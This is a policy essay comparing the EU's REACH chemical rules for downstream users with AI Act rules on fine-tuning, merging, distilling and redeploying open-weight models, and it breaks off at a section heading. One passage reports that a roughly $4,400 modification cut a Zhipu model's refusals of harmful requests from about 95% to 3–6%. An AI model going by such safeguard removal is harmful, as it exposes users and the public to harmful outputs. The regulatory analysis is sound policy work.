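# Downstream user duties under REACH as a template for rules on modifying open-weight AI models

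## How REACH divides responsibility, and who modifies open-weight models

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals. The law, Regulation 1907/2006, came into force on 1 June 2007. It puts duties on companies that make or import chemicals, and on companies that buy and use them, such as paint makers, electroplaters, cleaning firms and garages. REACH calls these buyers downstream users. A downstream user has to check whether its supplier's safety assessment covers how it uses the chemical. If the assessment doesn't cover that use, the user has to change something or do its own assessment.

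Open-weight AI models raise a similar problem of shared responsibility. Anyone can download the weights of such a model (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) and then run or change it, so the model that reaches the public may differ from the one its developer tested. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) observes that regulators have so far focused on the original developers and paid much less attention to the people who modify their models. Whether the chemical rules are a usable template for regulating those people depends first on how the two supply chains compare.

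### A solvent on its way to a car workshop

Under REACH, a substance is a chemical element or compound, such as butyl acetate, a solvent that thins car paint for spraying and then evaporates. A mixture is several substances blended together, such as the paint.

Butyl acetate catches fire easily, and its vapour can make people drowsy. These hazards are properties of the substance, whereas exposure, the amount that reaches a person or a river, depends on how people use it. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance for downstream users* (2014) illustrates the difference with a concentrated surface cleaner. One worker sprays it for an hour a day in a room where half the air changes each hour; another sprays it for eight hours a day outdoors. The hazards are the same in both cases, so judging whether the work is safe also requires knowing how long each worker sprays and how much fresh air there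 is. When an assessor has found that a set of conditions keeps the risk under control, REACH calls the written description of those conditions an exposure scenario.

The company that makes the butyl acetate must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) once its yearly output passes a minimum tonnage. The company submits a dossier on the solvent's hazards and expected exposure, and becomes the registrant. A company that imported it from outside the EU would have the same duty.

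A paint company that then buys the solvent and blends it with resin and pigment is a formulator. Its customer may be a formulator too, since some companies make only pigment pastes or additive solutions for other paint makers, and a substance can go through several rounds of blending before anyone applies it. A wholesaler who stores the finished tins and resells them unopened is a distributor, not a downstream user, although REACH gives distributors some duties of their own. A shop that mixes paint on the premises counts as a downstream user.

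The workshop that sprays the paint onto a car door is at the bottom of the chain, and it is an end user because it uses up the paint and passes none on. ECHA separates industrial end users, who work at industrial sites, from professional ones such as craftsmen, farmers and mobile cleaners. A car owner who touches up a scratch at home is a consumer and has no downstream user duties.

Suppliers of hazardous chemicals must provide a safety data sheet covering hazards, handling, protective equipment and first aid, and for some substances they attach exposure scenarios. According to the European Chemicals Agency's factsheet for users, *Safety data sheets and exposure scenarios*, recipients must compare these documents with actual practice on site. The formulator has the harder job because it must turn information about separate ingredients into advice about a paint, while the workshop only has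 to check its own spraying.

### Why the burden of proof moved to firms

Before REACH, European law had separate rules for "new" chemicals, which came onto the market after 18 September 1981, and "existing" ones, which were already on sale by then (Rogers 2003). New chemicals had to be tested. For existing ones, governments or the general public had to show that a chemical was dangerous, according to a critic quoted by the journalist Laurence Frost in 2001. About 30,000 substances were in this untested group, and by Frost's account they made up 99% of those then selling in significant quantities.

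So the rules were strictest for a small fraction of the market. A company with a new and perhaps safer solvent had to pay for tests that the makers of older, competing solvents had never run. Meanwhile, authorities with limited staff faced tens of thousands of substances and lacked the data to decide where to start. Rogers calls the many chemicals that nobody had ever assessed the "burden of the past."

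The European Commission's White Paper *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001) proposed a single system for old and new substances, with industry organising and funding the testing. In its impact assessment two years later, the Commission justified the change by saying it was widely accepted that existing law could not respond adequately to public concern about chemicals. The regulation that followed reversed the burden of proof. A company must produce safety data before selling a substance, and authorities can still examine dossiers and restrict or ban particular uses.

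Lawmakers divided responsibility among the firms that make, import and use chemicals. Recital 25 of REACH gives the responsibility to assess risks "in the first place" to those who make or import a substance, but only above a certain volume, so that they can bear the burden. Recital 16 places on all of industry, including firms that only use chemicals, a general duty of care that applies under "reasonably foreseeable conditions".

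REACH involves users because they know about working conditions that suppliers may not. A solvent maker can measure the temperature at which butyl acetate ignites, but it can't tell from its laboratory whether a garage four sales down the chain sprays inside an extraction booth or with the door propped open. The European Chemicals Agency acknowledges that registrants may know little about what happens to a substance further down the chain, yet their assessments must cover its whole life, from manufacture through blending and use to waste. REACH therefore relies on users to describe their working conditions to suppliers, preferably through trade associations, and on registrants to send back exposure scenarios based on those descriptions. A firm may keep its process secret, but it must then do the assessment itself where the law requires one.

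### An open-weight model on its way to an app

In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from full open source, which people often confuse. Developers of open-weight models release the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, while full open source also includes the training data and code. Most well-known model families, including Meta's Llama, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, are only open-weight. Someone who modifies one of these models has all its parameters but may know little about how it was trained.

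Qwen is a good example because so many people build on it. The Qwen team says it has released more than 460 models, from which others have made over 300,000 derivatives, according to *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba's role as the developer is roughly that of the solvent maker, since it releases the base model that everyone downstream builds on.

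The first of these is a fine-tuner, who continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples to adjust its parameters for a particular task. The holiday-rental company Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models for customer support on a US provider's servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a small news site's summary of a congressional report. One of them, a fine-tuned model, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

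Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many fine-tuners train a low-rank adapter instead. They freeze the original weights and learn a correction to each big table of numbers, written as the product of two much thinner tables. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of width 8 together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The adapter is a small file that its maker can publish separately or fold into the base model.

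Next, suppose a hobbyist finds two fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen model, one good at Italian and one good at programming, and wants both skills in one model. Merging combines the parameters of several models directly, in the simplest case by averaging each number with its counterpart. It needs no new training and little computing power, and it produces a model that neither fine-tuner has seen.

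A hosting company may then put the merged model on its own servers and sell access to it. Hosts often quantise a model first, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to a quarter, usually with some loss of accuracy. A host that leaves the weights alone is a redeployer. One that quantises has, strictly speaking, changed them, and it is debatable whether that should make it a modifier. Finally, the app maker sends its customers' questions to the host, adds instructions and perhaps software tools, and may never hold a copy of the weights.

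Distillation falls slightly outside this chain because it doesn't copy the original model's parameters. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, often to get a cheaper model with similar abilities. The new model learns the original's behaviour but may lack its safeguards. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that US lawmakers worry about missing safeguards in models that Chinese companies distilled from American ones without permission.

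Williams and colleagues use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another party's model by fine-tuning, by "scaffolding" (building software around the model that extends what it can do) or by other techniques. The term covers fine-tuners, hobbyists, and app makers whose tools amount to scaffolding, but not companies that use a model as it is. Downstream developers can raise risk, even by accident, by making a model more capable or weakening its safety features. The original developer cannot foresee every modification, and the modifier may know too little about the base model to judge what a change has done. Much the same reasoning led REACH to involve the users of chemicals.

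Two differences, however, affect the rest of the comparison. First, when the workshop sprays butyl acetate, the exposure changes but the hazards remain those the registrant measured, whereas fine-tuning Qwen changes its parameters and so may change the hazard itself. Second, a solvent buyer has a supplier to write to, and the supplier knows where to send a revised safety data sheet, but nobody needs a contract to download weights. Bot Mutiny notes that Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor kept a commercial agreement with one.

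### Open-weight models in late 2026

Rules for modifiers matter because open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones that companies offer only through their own services. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

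The gap between open and closed models used to be much wider. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* compiled a composite of four tests on which Llama 2, a leading open-weight model of 2023, scored 39.9 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. With the current gap, an ability that appears in a closed model this winter could be available by summer in a model that anyone can modify.

Companies are building on these models as well as experimenting with them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), published by the news site The Record, describes an investigation by two US House committees, which found start-ups and Fortune 500 companies adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The committees' three examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. DoorDash told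 the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, according to Bot Mutiny, and that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

The chairmen who signed the report object to the models' Chinese origin and want the United States to build its own, so the report is partly advocacy. But most of what they describe would be true of a model from any country. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from, and that tracing the adapted models is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. For example, Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the base model.

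Modifying a model can also remove its safety features. Bot Mutiny gives the committees' figures for the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which originally refused about 95% of harmful requests. Modification costing an estimated $4,400 reduced that to 3–6%.

### Earlier comparisons with chemicals

In a 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Dodds offers a thought experiment based on REACH's rule that companies without safety data can't enter the market. REACH also makes registrants of the same substance share test results and costs, which reduces animal testing. Under a similar system for AI, companies in defined fields such as facial recognition would register their systems, test them by agreed methods and pool data, perhaps through a trust. Dodds notes that personal data complicates sharing and that few applications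 may have similar enough data needs. The post mentions reuse of trained models only at the end, as something companies might have to allow after some years, and assigns no duties to those who reuse them.

Other writers have focused more on how late the harm was discovered. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals that spread widely before researchers understood their effects on human health. It also mentions the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's comparison with asbestos, which was useful, ended up hidden everywhere and proved very hard to remove. Both comparisons support caution before release, but they leave open how a maker and a user should divide the work of assessment.

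No published work appears to take REACH's downstream user rules as a model for people who modify AI. Williams and colleagues come closest, in an appendix of case studies from other industries. Their section on chemicals and food covers explosives precursors, food additives and the tracing of food through its supply chain, but it concentrates on upstream controls that prevent misuse or contamination further down. REACH's downstream user rules put the duty on the firm that has bought the product and is about to use it.

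## When a user of someone else's product becomes its producer

Lawmakers who put duties on the buyers of a product have to define who counts as a buyer and how much a buyer can change the product before counting as its maker. Under REACH, this depends on what a firm does with each substance. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI models and the products that contain them, puts most of its duties on "providers", and the European Commission has had to work out when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider.

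### Who is a downstream user

Point 13 of *Article 3 Definitions* (2016) defines a downstream user under REACH as a person or company established in the EU, other than the manufacturer or importer, that uses a substance, alone or in a mixture, "in the course of his industrial or professional activities". Distributors and consumers are not downstream users.

The European Chemicals Agency points out that the rules apply however few people a business employs, so a self-employed painter is a downstream user. "Use" covers almost anything, including processing, mixing, storing a substance or moving it from one container to another. Storage alone would make every warehouse a downstream user, but REACH separately defines a distributor as a firm that "only stores and places on the market" a substance for others. A wholesaler who pours solvent from drums into smaller cans does more than this and becomes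 a downstream user, although the solvent is the same. A firm that just puts its own brand on someone else's tins is still a distributor.

A firm has a separate role for each substance, so it can have several roles at once. A paint company might make one pigment, buy butyl acetate from a plant in Belgium and import an additive from Japan. It would then be a manufacturer, a downstream user and an importer.

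The role also belongs to whoever does the work, even if someone else owns the product. When a supermarket hires a blending company to make its own-brand detergent, the blending company is the downstream user. The supermarket may want to prepare the safety data sheet itself to protect its recipe, but the European Chemicals Agency says this does not change the blending company's responsibilities.

### Blending, reacting and importing

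A paint company that stirs butyl acetate into resin and pigment stays a downstream user, because each ingredient is still the substance it bought. Dissolving a substance in water is also a use. But a firm that reacts an acid with a base creates a new substance, which makes it a manufacturer. The skill or money involved doesn't matter, so mixing a car paint from forty ingredients is still a use, while even a crude neutralisation in a tank is manufacture.

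REACH makes exceptions for reactions that are simply part of using a product. A dyer, for example, doesn't have to register the substance formed when a reactive dye colours cloth. But a firm that neutralises an acid and sells the leftover calcium sulphate does have to register it, because the firm is putting a new substance on the market.

A firm can change its role under REACH just by buying a chemical from abroad. REACH defines a manufacturer as a company that is established in the EU and makes the substance there, so a Japanese solvent maker can't register its own product. A German paint company that orders directly from Japan brings the solvent into the EU's customs territory and becomes the importer, with the same registration duty as a manufacturer. A purchase from Switzerland also counts as an import, but one from Norway does not, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area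 and applies REACH. The paint company has this duty even if it uses the solvent exactly as it did when it bought from Belgium, because no supplier inside the EU has registered the solvent it now imports.

*Article 8 Only representative of a non-Community manufacturer* (2016) allows the Japanese maker to relieve its customers of this duty by appointing a person or company in the EU as its "only representative", who takes over the importers' obligations for that substance. The representative must have enough practical experience of handling chemicals, and must keep current records of the quantities imported, the customers and the supply of the latest safety data sheet. The maker must inform its importers of the appointment, and they then count as downstream users. The European Chemicals Agency recommends that they get written confirmation from the representative, which seems wise because a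 buyer who is wrong about the arrangement may be an importer of an unregistered substance.

A similar rule covers substances that leave the EU and come back, for example after a Swiss company blends them into a mixture. The re-importer is a downstream user if it can document that the substance is identical to one that someone in its supply chain registered in the EU. In both cases, a firm can remain a user of a foreign product as long as someone in the EU is responsible for the substance.

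REACH's downstream user duties don't apply to consumers, although someone who sprays a car door at home breathes the same solvent as a professional, probably with worse ventilation. Instead, registrants have to cover consumer uses in their assessments where relevant. This works reasonably well if suppliers can predict what people will do at home and if the effects stay there, but neither assumption is safe for AI models.

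### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is roughly what a developer releases as weights, and a system is a product that contains a model, such as a customer service chatbot. The rules for modifiers concern general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a working test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

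The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, even if the model is free. Uploading a model for the first time to a public repository from which people in the EU can download it counts as placing it on the market, and the provider is then the developer, not the company that runs the repository. If one company commissions a model from another and then releases it, the commissioning company is the provider. In the detergent example, by contrast, REACH's duties fall on the company that blends the detergent, not on the supermarket whose name is on the bottle.

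The Act's preamble mentions that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when this makes the modifier a provider. The European Commission states in its guidelines that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

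The Commission uses training compute as an "indicative criterion" for a significant change. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

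The Commission expects a modification of this size to use a lot of new data and change the model noticeably. It also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a change would affect systemic risk. REACH involves downstream users for a similar reason.

In the Commission's view, an original developer that keeps training its own model is still working on the same model, however much compute it adds. The one-third test applies only when someone else makes the change. With closed models, it can be unclear who made the change, because a customer may send examples to the developer's servers and use the resulting fine-tuned model without ever holding its weights. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, and someone who has downloaded an open-weight model clearly controls them.

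REACH's distinction between blending and reacting would be hard to apply to AI models. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour from within, which looks more like a chemical reaction than like mixing pigment into resin, so almost every fine-tuner would be a manufacturer. There is also no agreed way to establish whether a model is new, whereas chemists can usually establish this for a substance from its composition. The Commission chose to use compute, which modifiers can at least try to estimate, though it called compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

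### What the modifier then has to do

Becoming a provider is less onerous than it sounds, because the preamble limits a modifier's duties to the modification. Suppose a company retrains a general-purpose model on so many legal documents that it passes the one-third mark. The company must document what it changed and which new data it used, and supply that information to the authorities on request and to businesses that build on its model. It must have a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there. It does not have to describe how the original developer trained the model, which it may have no way of knowing. The Act exempts some open-source releases from some of these duties.

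If the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission treats the modified model as having systemic risk too. The modifier must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The guidelines do not repeat here that the modifier's duties cover only the modification, and it is hard to see how that limit would work. A company can describe just the training data it used itself, but testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks means testing the whole model.

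The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few current modifications may meet the one-third criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". In its *General FAQ*, it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A spokesperson explained in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and should not carry the full obligations for a small change.

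Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), a group of compliance professionals, write in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that modifiers may find the threshold hard to measure, particularly without information from the original developer. They also write that some changes take little compute but greatly alter a model's behaviour and risks. The cheap modification that removed most of the refusals from Zhipu's model is probably one such change.

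It is unclear whether such a change makes someone a provider. It could under the wording of the guidelines, since a third of the compute is only an indication and the underlying question is whether capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. But the FAQ equates the exceptional circumstances with meeting the one-third threshold, and a fine-tuner who read only that page would conclude that nothing was required. Endal and colleagues also describe a competing scheme by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who would count fine-tuning, distillation and tampering with parameters to remove safeguards as substantial modifications because they change a model's behaviour and risk. Adding a searchable library of documents or writing special instructions for the model would usually not count. Their scheme fits the word "significant" better than the compute test does, but it would also turn a very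 large number of people into providers, which the Commission was trying to avoid.

### Changing what a system is for

A separate route to becoming a provider, Article 25 of the AI Act, concerns systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. As Endal and colleagues explain, a business takes over the provider's role if it

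- puts its own brand on a high-risk system,
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards, or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in the conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects either the system's compliance with those requirements or its intended purpose. Endal and colleagues find this definition vague, and note that the technical standards meant to make the assessment workable had not yet appeared when they wrote.

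Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a user can become a provider regardless of how much compute they use. Suppose a recruitment agency buys a general writing assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants. The agency has turned a low-risk product into a high-risk one and becomes the provider of the result, even if it hasn't changed any of the model's weights. Article 25 is closer to REACH in this respect than the one-third test is, because it depends on what people do with the product.

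The consequences differ, though. A workshop that uses a solvent in a way its supplier never assessed remains a downstream user under REACH and must address the gap itself, while the recruitment agency becomes the provider of the whole system under the AI Act. Similarly, a firm that relabels a tin of paint is still a distributor under REACH, but the AI Act makes a firm that relabels a high-risk AI system its provider. This difference makes some sense, because buyers of a relabelled AI system may not know who built it, whereas hazardous paint at least comes with a safety data sheet.

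Some people have suggested that the risk-based reasoning of Article 25 should also guide decisions about modified models, according to Endal and colleagues, who leave the question open.

### A hobbyist, a distiller and an importer

Suppose a student trains an adapter for one of Alibaba's Qwen models and uploads it for anyone to use. She has used a tiny fraction of the compute that trained Qwen, far below the one-third threshold. She may be outside the provider rules anyway, because the Act's definition of making a model available requires a "commercial activity", though not payment. A definition modelled on REACH's Article 3(13) would also exclude her, because she is not acting in an industrial or professional capacity.

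If the hobbyist did the same work as a freelancer for a paying client, the AI Act would probably still treat her the same way, because the compute is still tiny. Under a rule modelled on REACH, she would take on a downstream user's duties because she would now be a professional. Professional status seems a better guide to who can be expected to handle paperwork than to who can do harm. A model that an amateur uploads can end up in thousands of products, unlike paint that an amateur mixes and keeps at home. A rule that copied REACH's Article 3(13) word for word would exclude unpaid hobbyists, even those who publish models without safeguards, so covering them would require an added rule about publication.

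Distillation raises a different problem, because the student model may not contain any of the teacher's weights. A company that trains a model from scratch on the teacher's outputs has not modified the teacher in the European Commission's sense. It becomes a provider in its own right if the result qualifies as a general-purpose model and goes on the EU market. The Commission does not require it to count the compute that trained the teacher, so a student could learn a good deal from a model with systemic risk and still be well under 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company starts from a small open-weight model instead, it is modifying that model, and the one-third test compares the compute it uses with the compute that trained the small model, not the teacher.

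The chemical counterpart of distilling an AI model would be studying a competitor's solvent and then synthesising a different substance with the same useful properties. REACH would treat the firm that did this as the manufacturer of a new substance, which it would have to register if it made enough. The AI Act likewise treats the distiller as a maker, but its duties grow with the compute that went into the student model, while REACH's grow with the quantity the firm produces.

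In the last case, a Belgian software company builds a foreign open-weight model into a product without changing it. If the developer uploaded the model to a repository that Europeans can use, the developer is the model's provider, wherever it is based, and the Belgian company is responsible only for its own system. The same division of responsibility applies by default if the developer first supplied the model to a customer outside the EU who later sells a European product containing it.

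The Belgian company's position changes if the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the model's use in systems meant for that market. The company that builds the model into a European product then becomes the model's provider. The Belgian company could therefore be responsible for documenting and summarising the training of a model it had only downloaded. The rule that limits a modifier's duties to the modification wouldn't help, because the company hasn't modified anything. Oddly, it would be better off in this respect if it had modified a model available in the EU, since it would then have to document only its own work.

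This reverses REACH's import rule, which puts the maker's duties on the EU buyer of a chemical unless the foreign maker volunteers to take them on through an only representative. The foreign maker of an AI model carries the duties unless it opts out, and it loses only the European market by doing so. Under REACH's arrangement, inspectors can always find a responsible firm inside the EU. Its disadvantage for AI is that the buyer of a finished model can test its behaviour but can't recover a list of its training data, whereas an importer of butyl acetate can send a sample to a laboratory.

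### The missing middle

A downstream user has much lighter duties under REACH than a registrant. It must check that the supplier's assessment covers its use and tell the supplier about any new information on hazards. These duties begin when it uses the chemical, whether or not it modifies the chemical.

The AI Act has no close equivalent for general-purpose models. One case in Endal and colleagues is an IT company that sells, under its own brand, a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company writes instructions for the model and connects the model to customers' documents. At first it couldn't tell whether this made it a model provider, and it struggled to get documentation from OpenAI. The conclusion was that it had no duties as a model provider, and none under the high-risk rules because its terms and technical measures excluded high-risk uses. A company that fine-tuned an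 open-weight model with a fifth of the original compute would probably be in the same position.

The Act calls the IT company a "downstream provider", meaning that it provides a system with a model inside. At the level of the model, this status mainly gives the company rights. Downstream providers are supposed to receive documentation from the model's provider and can complain to the Commission if the provider breaks the rules. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the Commission has set up a dedicated channel for these complaints. The rules for general-purpose models contain no matching duty for downstream providers to check that the developer's tests covered their use of the model, or to tell the developer about a danger they discover.

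A modifier is either a provider, with duties that usually extend only to its own change, or it has no duties concerning the model. It may still have duties concerning its system. For example, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to a machine since August 2026, and the high-risk rules will require much more. But these duties depend on the finished product, so they don't cover someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes the weights without ever building a product.

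Some businesses voluntarily do more than the Act requires. Endal and colleagues describe a cautious approach in which a firm records every adaptation it makes, and the IT company chose to do this. The records would probably be useful for its own engineering anyway. This is weak evidence that a middle status would be affordable, because these firms already employ compliance advisers, and one of the advisers is a co-author. But it does suggest that simple record-keeping is not what businesses fear about becoming a provider.

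### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The guidelines are not binding. They set out how the European Commission reads the Act and will enforce it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission has also reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines. The Commission's FAQ still gave the one-third figure in April 2026.

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

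Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues point out that a company that substantially modifies one of these older models may have to meet its own duties before the original developer has to provide the information that would make this easier.

The AI Office also has far too few staff to check every modifier individually, even if each had only a light duty. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Qwen alone has more than 300,000 derivatives. This is a practical argument for a high threshold, whether or not compute is a good measure of danger.

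Article 25 will matter later than planned. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the "digital omnibus on AI", a package of amendments to the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the package postpones the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into products that the EU already regulates. A recruitment agency that repurposes a chatbot therefore has at least another year before the high-risk requirements apply. National authorities, which will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, may also need the time. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real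 and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

The omnibus's most immediate effect on small modifiers may be a new ban. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps. The ban depends on what a system generates and has no compute threshold, so a person who uses little compute to fine-tune an image model and sells it as a nudification app can break the law without becoming the provider of a model.

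## Uses the supplier has assessed and uses it has not

Title V of REACH, which begins with Article 37, *Downstream user chemical safety assessments*, contains the rules for checking a use against the supplier's assessment. A user that finds a mismatch has up to a year to deal with it. The European Commission is unlikely to rewrite these rules soon, because it announced in April 2026 that it would not propose its long-delayed revision of REACH (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026).

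The simplest parallel in AI is a company that uses a model without changing it. Suppose a Dutch software company downloads an open-weight model and runs it as a bookkeeping agent for small businesses. (An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps.) The agent reads a client's email, enters invoices in the accounts and pays them from the client's bank account. The developer tested the model as a chatbot and with a web search tool, but never with a mailbox or a bank account. The software company is a redeployer, and a rule copied from Title V would require it to check whether the developer's tests covered this use.

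### What an exposure scenario specifies

Users receive exposure scenarios for hazardous substances registered at 10 tonnes a year or more, according to ECHA's *About exposure scenarios*. Each scenario describes the task, the concentration of the substance, how long the worker spends on the task, whether it happens indoors, and the measures that reduce exposure. Scenarios typically cover ventilation, protective equipment and administrative controls, according to *Common understanding on scaling* (Ahrens, 2015), a set of slides for a meeting of regulators and industry.

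A real scenario can be very specific. The cobalt scenario from Höganäs, a metal powder company, lists 13 worker tasks, from transferring the material to cleaning the equipment, and limits each site to 567 kg a day and 170 tonnes a year.

ECHA advises users to check first whether their use is on the list of identified uses in the safety data sheet. They then check that the exposure scenario includes every task they carry out, and finally compare their working conditions with the ones it describes. They compare protective measures by how well they work, so if the scenario calls for a mask that cuts exposure to a tenth, a mask that cuts it to a twenty-fifth is fine.

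ECHA's *How downstream users can handle exposure scenarios* (2016) includes the case of a company that applies fire-resistant coatings to steel, sometimes on building sites and sometimes in its own workshop. The supplier's scenario covers manual coating outdoors for more than four hours a day, with no breathing protection. This covers the building sites but not the workshop, where the coating and technique are the same but less fresh air reaches the worker. The supplier may have forgotten about indoor work or may have decided not to support it, and the company has to ask which.

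If everything matches, the user's only remaining duty under REACH is to document the check so that an inspector can follow it. A user with several suppliers may receive different scenarios for the same substance, in which case meeting the strictest one satisfies them all.

### Eight hours instead of four

An example with illustrative numbers shows where the limits of a scenario lie. Suppose a worker can safely breathe air containing 50 mg of a solvent per cubic metre, averaged over the working day. REACH calls this the derived no-effect level. The supplier assessed spraying for four hours a day with an extraction system that removes 90% of the vapour, and estimated an average exposure of 20 mg/m³. Dividing the exposure by the safe level gives the risk characterisation ratio:

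20 ÷ 50 = 0.4

Assessors treat a risk as controlled when this ratio is below 1. Suppose that several workshops buy the solvent and spray it for eight hours, and that exposure rises in proportion to time.

| Conditions | Exposure (mg/m³) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's scenario: 4 hours, 90% extraction | 20 | 0.4 |
| 8 hours, 95% extraction | 20 | 0.4 |
| 8 hours, 90% extraction | 40 | 0.8 |
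| 8 hours, no extraction | 400 | 8 |

The workshop without extraction is far outside the scenario, and its workers are in danger. The workshop with better extraction has made up for the longer hours, and REACH lets it show this by "scaling", a calculation in which a change in one condition compensates for a change in another. Scaling is possible only if the supplier provides the method and states which conditions may vary and by how much. The supplier must also have estimated exposure with a mathematical model, because measurements from a real site give the user no formula to apply.

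In the workshop with a ratio of 0.8, workers' exposure is below the safe level but twice what the supplier described. Under ECHA's 2014 guidance, a user can't use scaling to justify a higher exposure than the supplier's. The supplier may have had reasons to keep the ratio well below 1 that the workshop can't know about, such as the same worker being exposed to the solvent in several tasks during a shift.

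ECHA and industry groups later proposed giving users more latitude. ECHA's *Common understanding on scaling* (2015), a discussion paper, would let a supplier state an upper limit for the ratio, justified in its own safety report, and let users scale up to that limit. The workshop at 0.8 would then be inside the scenario if the supplier had set the limit at 0.8 or higher. The limit could be lower, since ECHA has published an example of an industry scaling tool with a limit of 0.5 for inhalation. The paper also proposed that users should not be able to justify replacing engineering controls with masks or gloves alone.

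The effect of time on exposure is also less simple in practice than in the table. ECETOC TRA, a widely used exposure model, counts any task of one to four hours as 0.6 of a full shift and anything longer as a full shift. Moving from four hours to eight therefore raises the exposure from 20 to about 33 mg/m³ and the ratio to 0.67, rather than the 0.8 in the table.

In another of ECHA's cases, a maker of construction chemicals receives a scenario that assumes a full shift and extraction that removes 90% of the dust. Its own extraction removes only 50%, which leaves five times as much dust in the air. But its workers spend less than an hour on the task, which the same model counts as a fifth of a shift, so the two differences cancel out. The company has also measured its workers' exposure and found it below the safe level. ECHA still regards the use as outside the scenario unless the supplier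 has provided for scaling. If the supplier has not, the company has to take further action, though it can use its measurements in its own assessment.

ECHA preferred suppliers to describe the most typical conditions of use and let users check by calculation, known as scaling, whether their own conditions are also safe. It judged that documents listing every safe combination of hours, concentration and ventilation would be far too long to be useful. Ahrens adds that scaling was never meant as a permanent way for individual users to "repair" unrealistic scenarios.

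### When the conditions do not match

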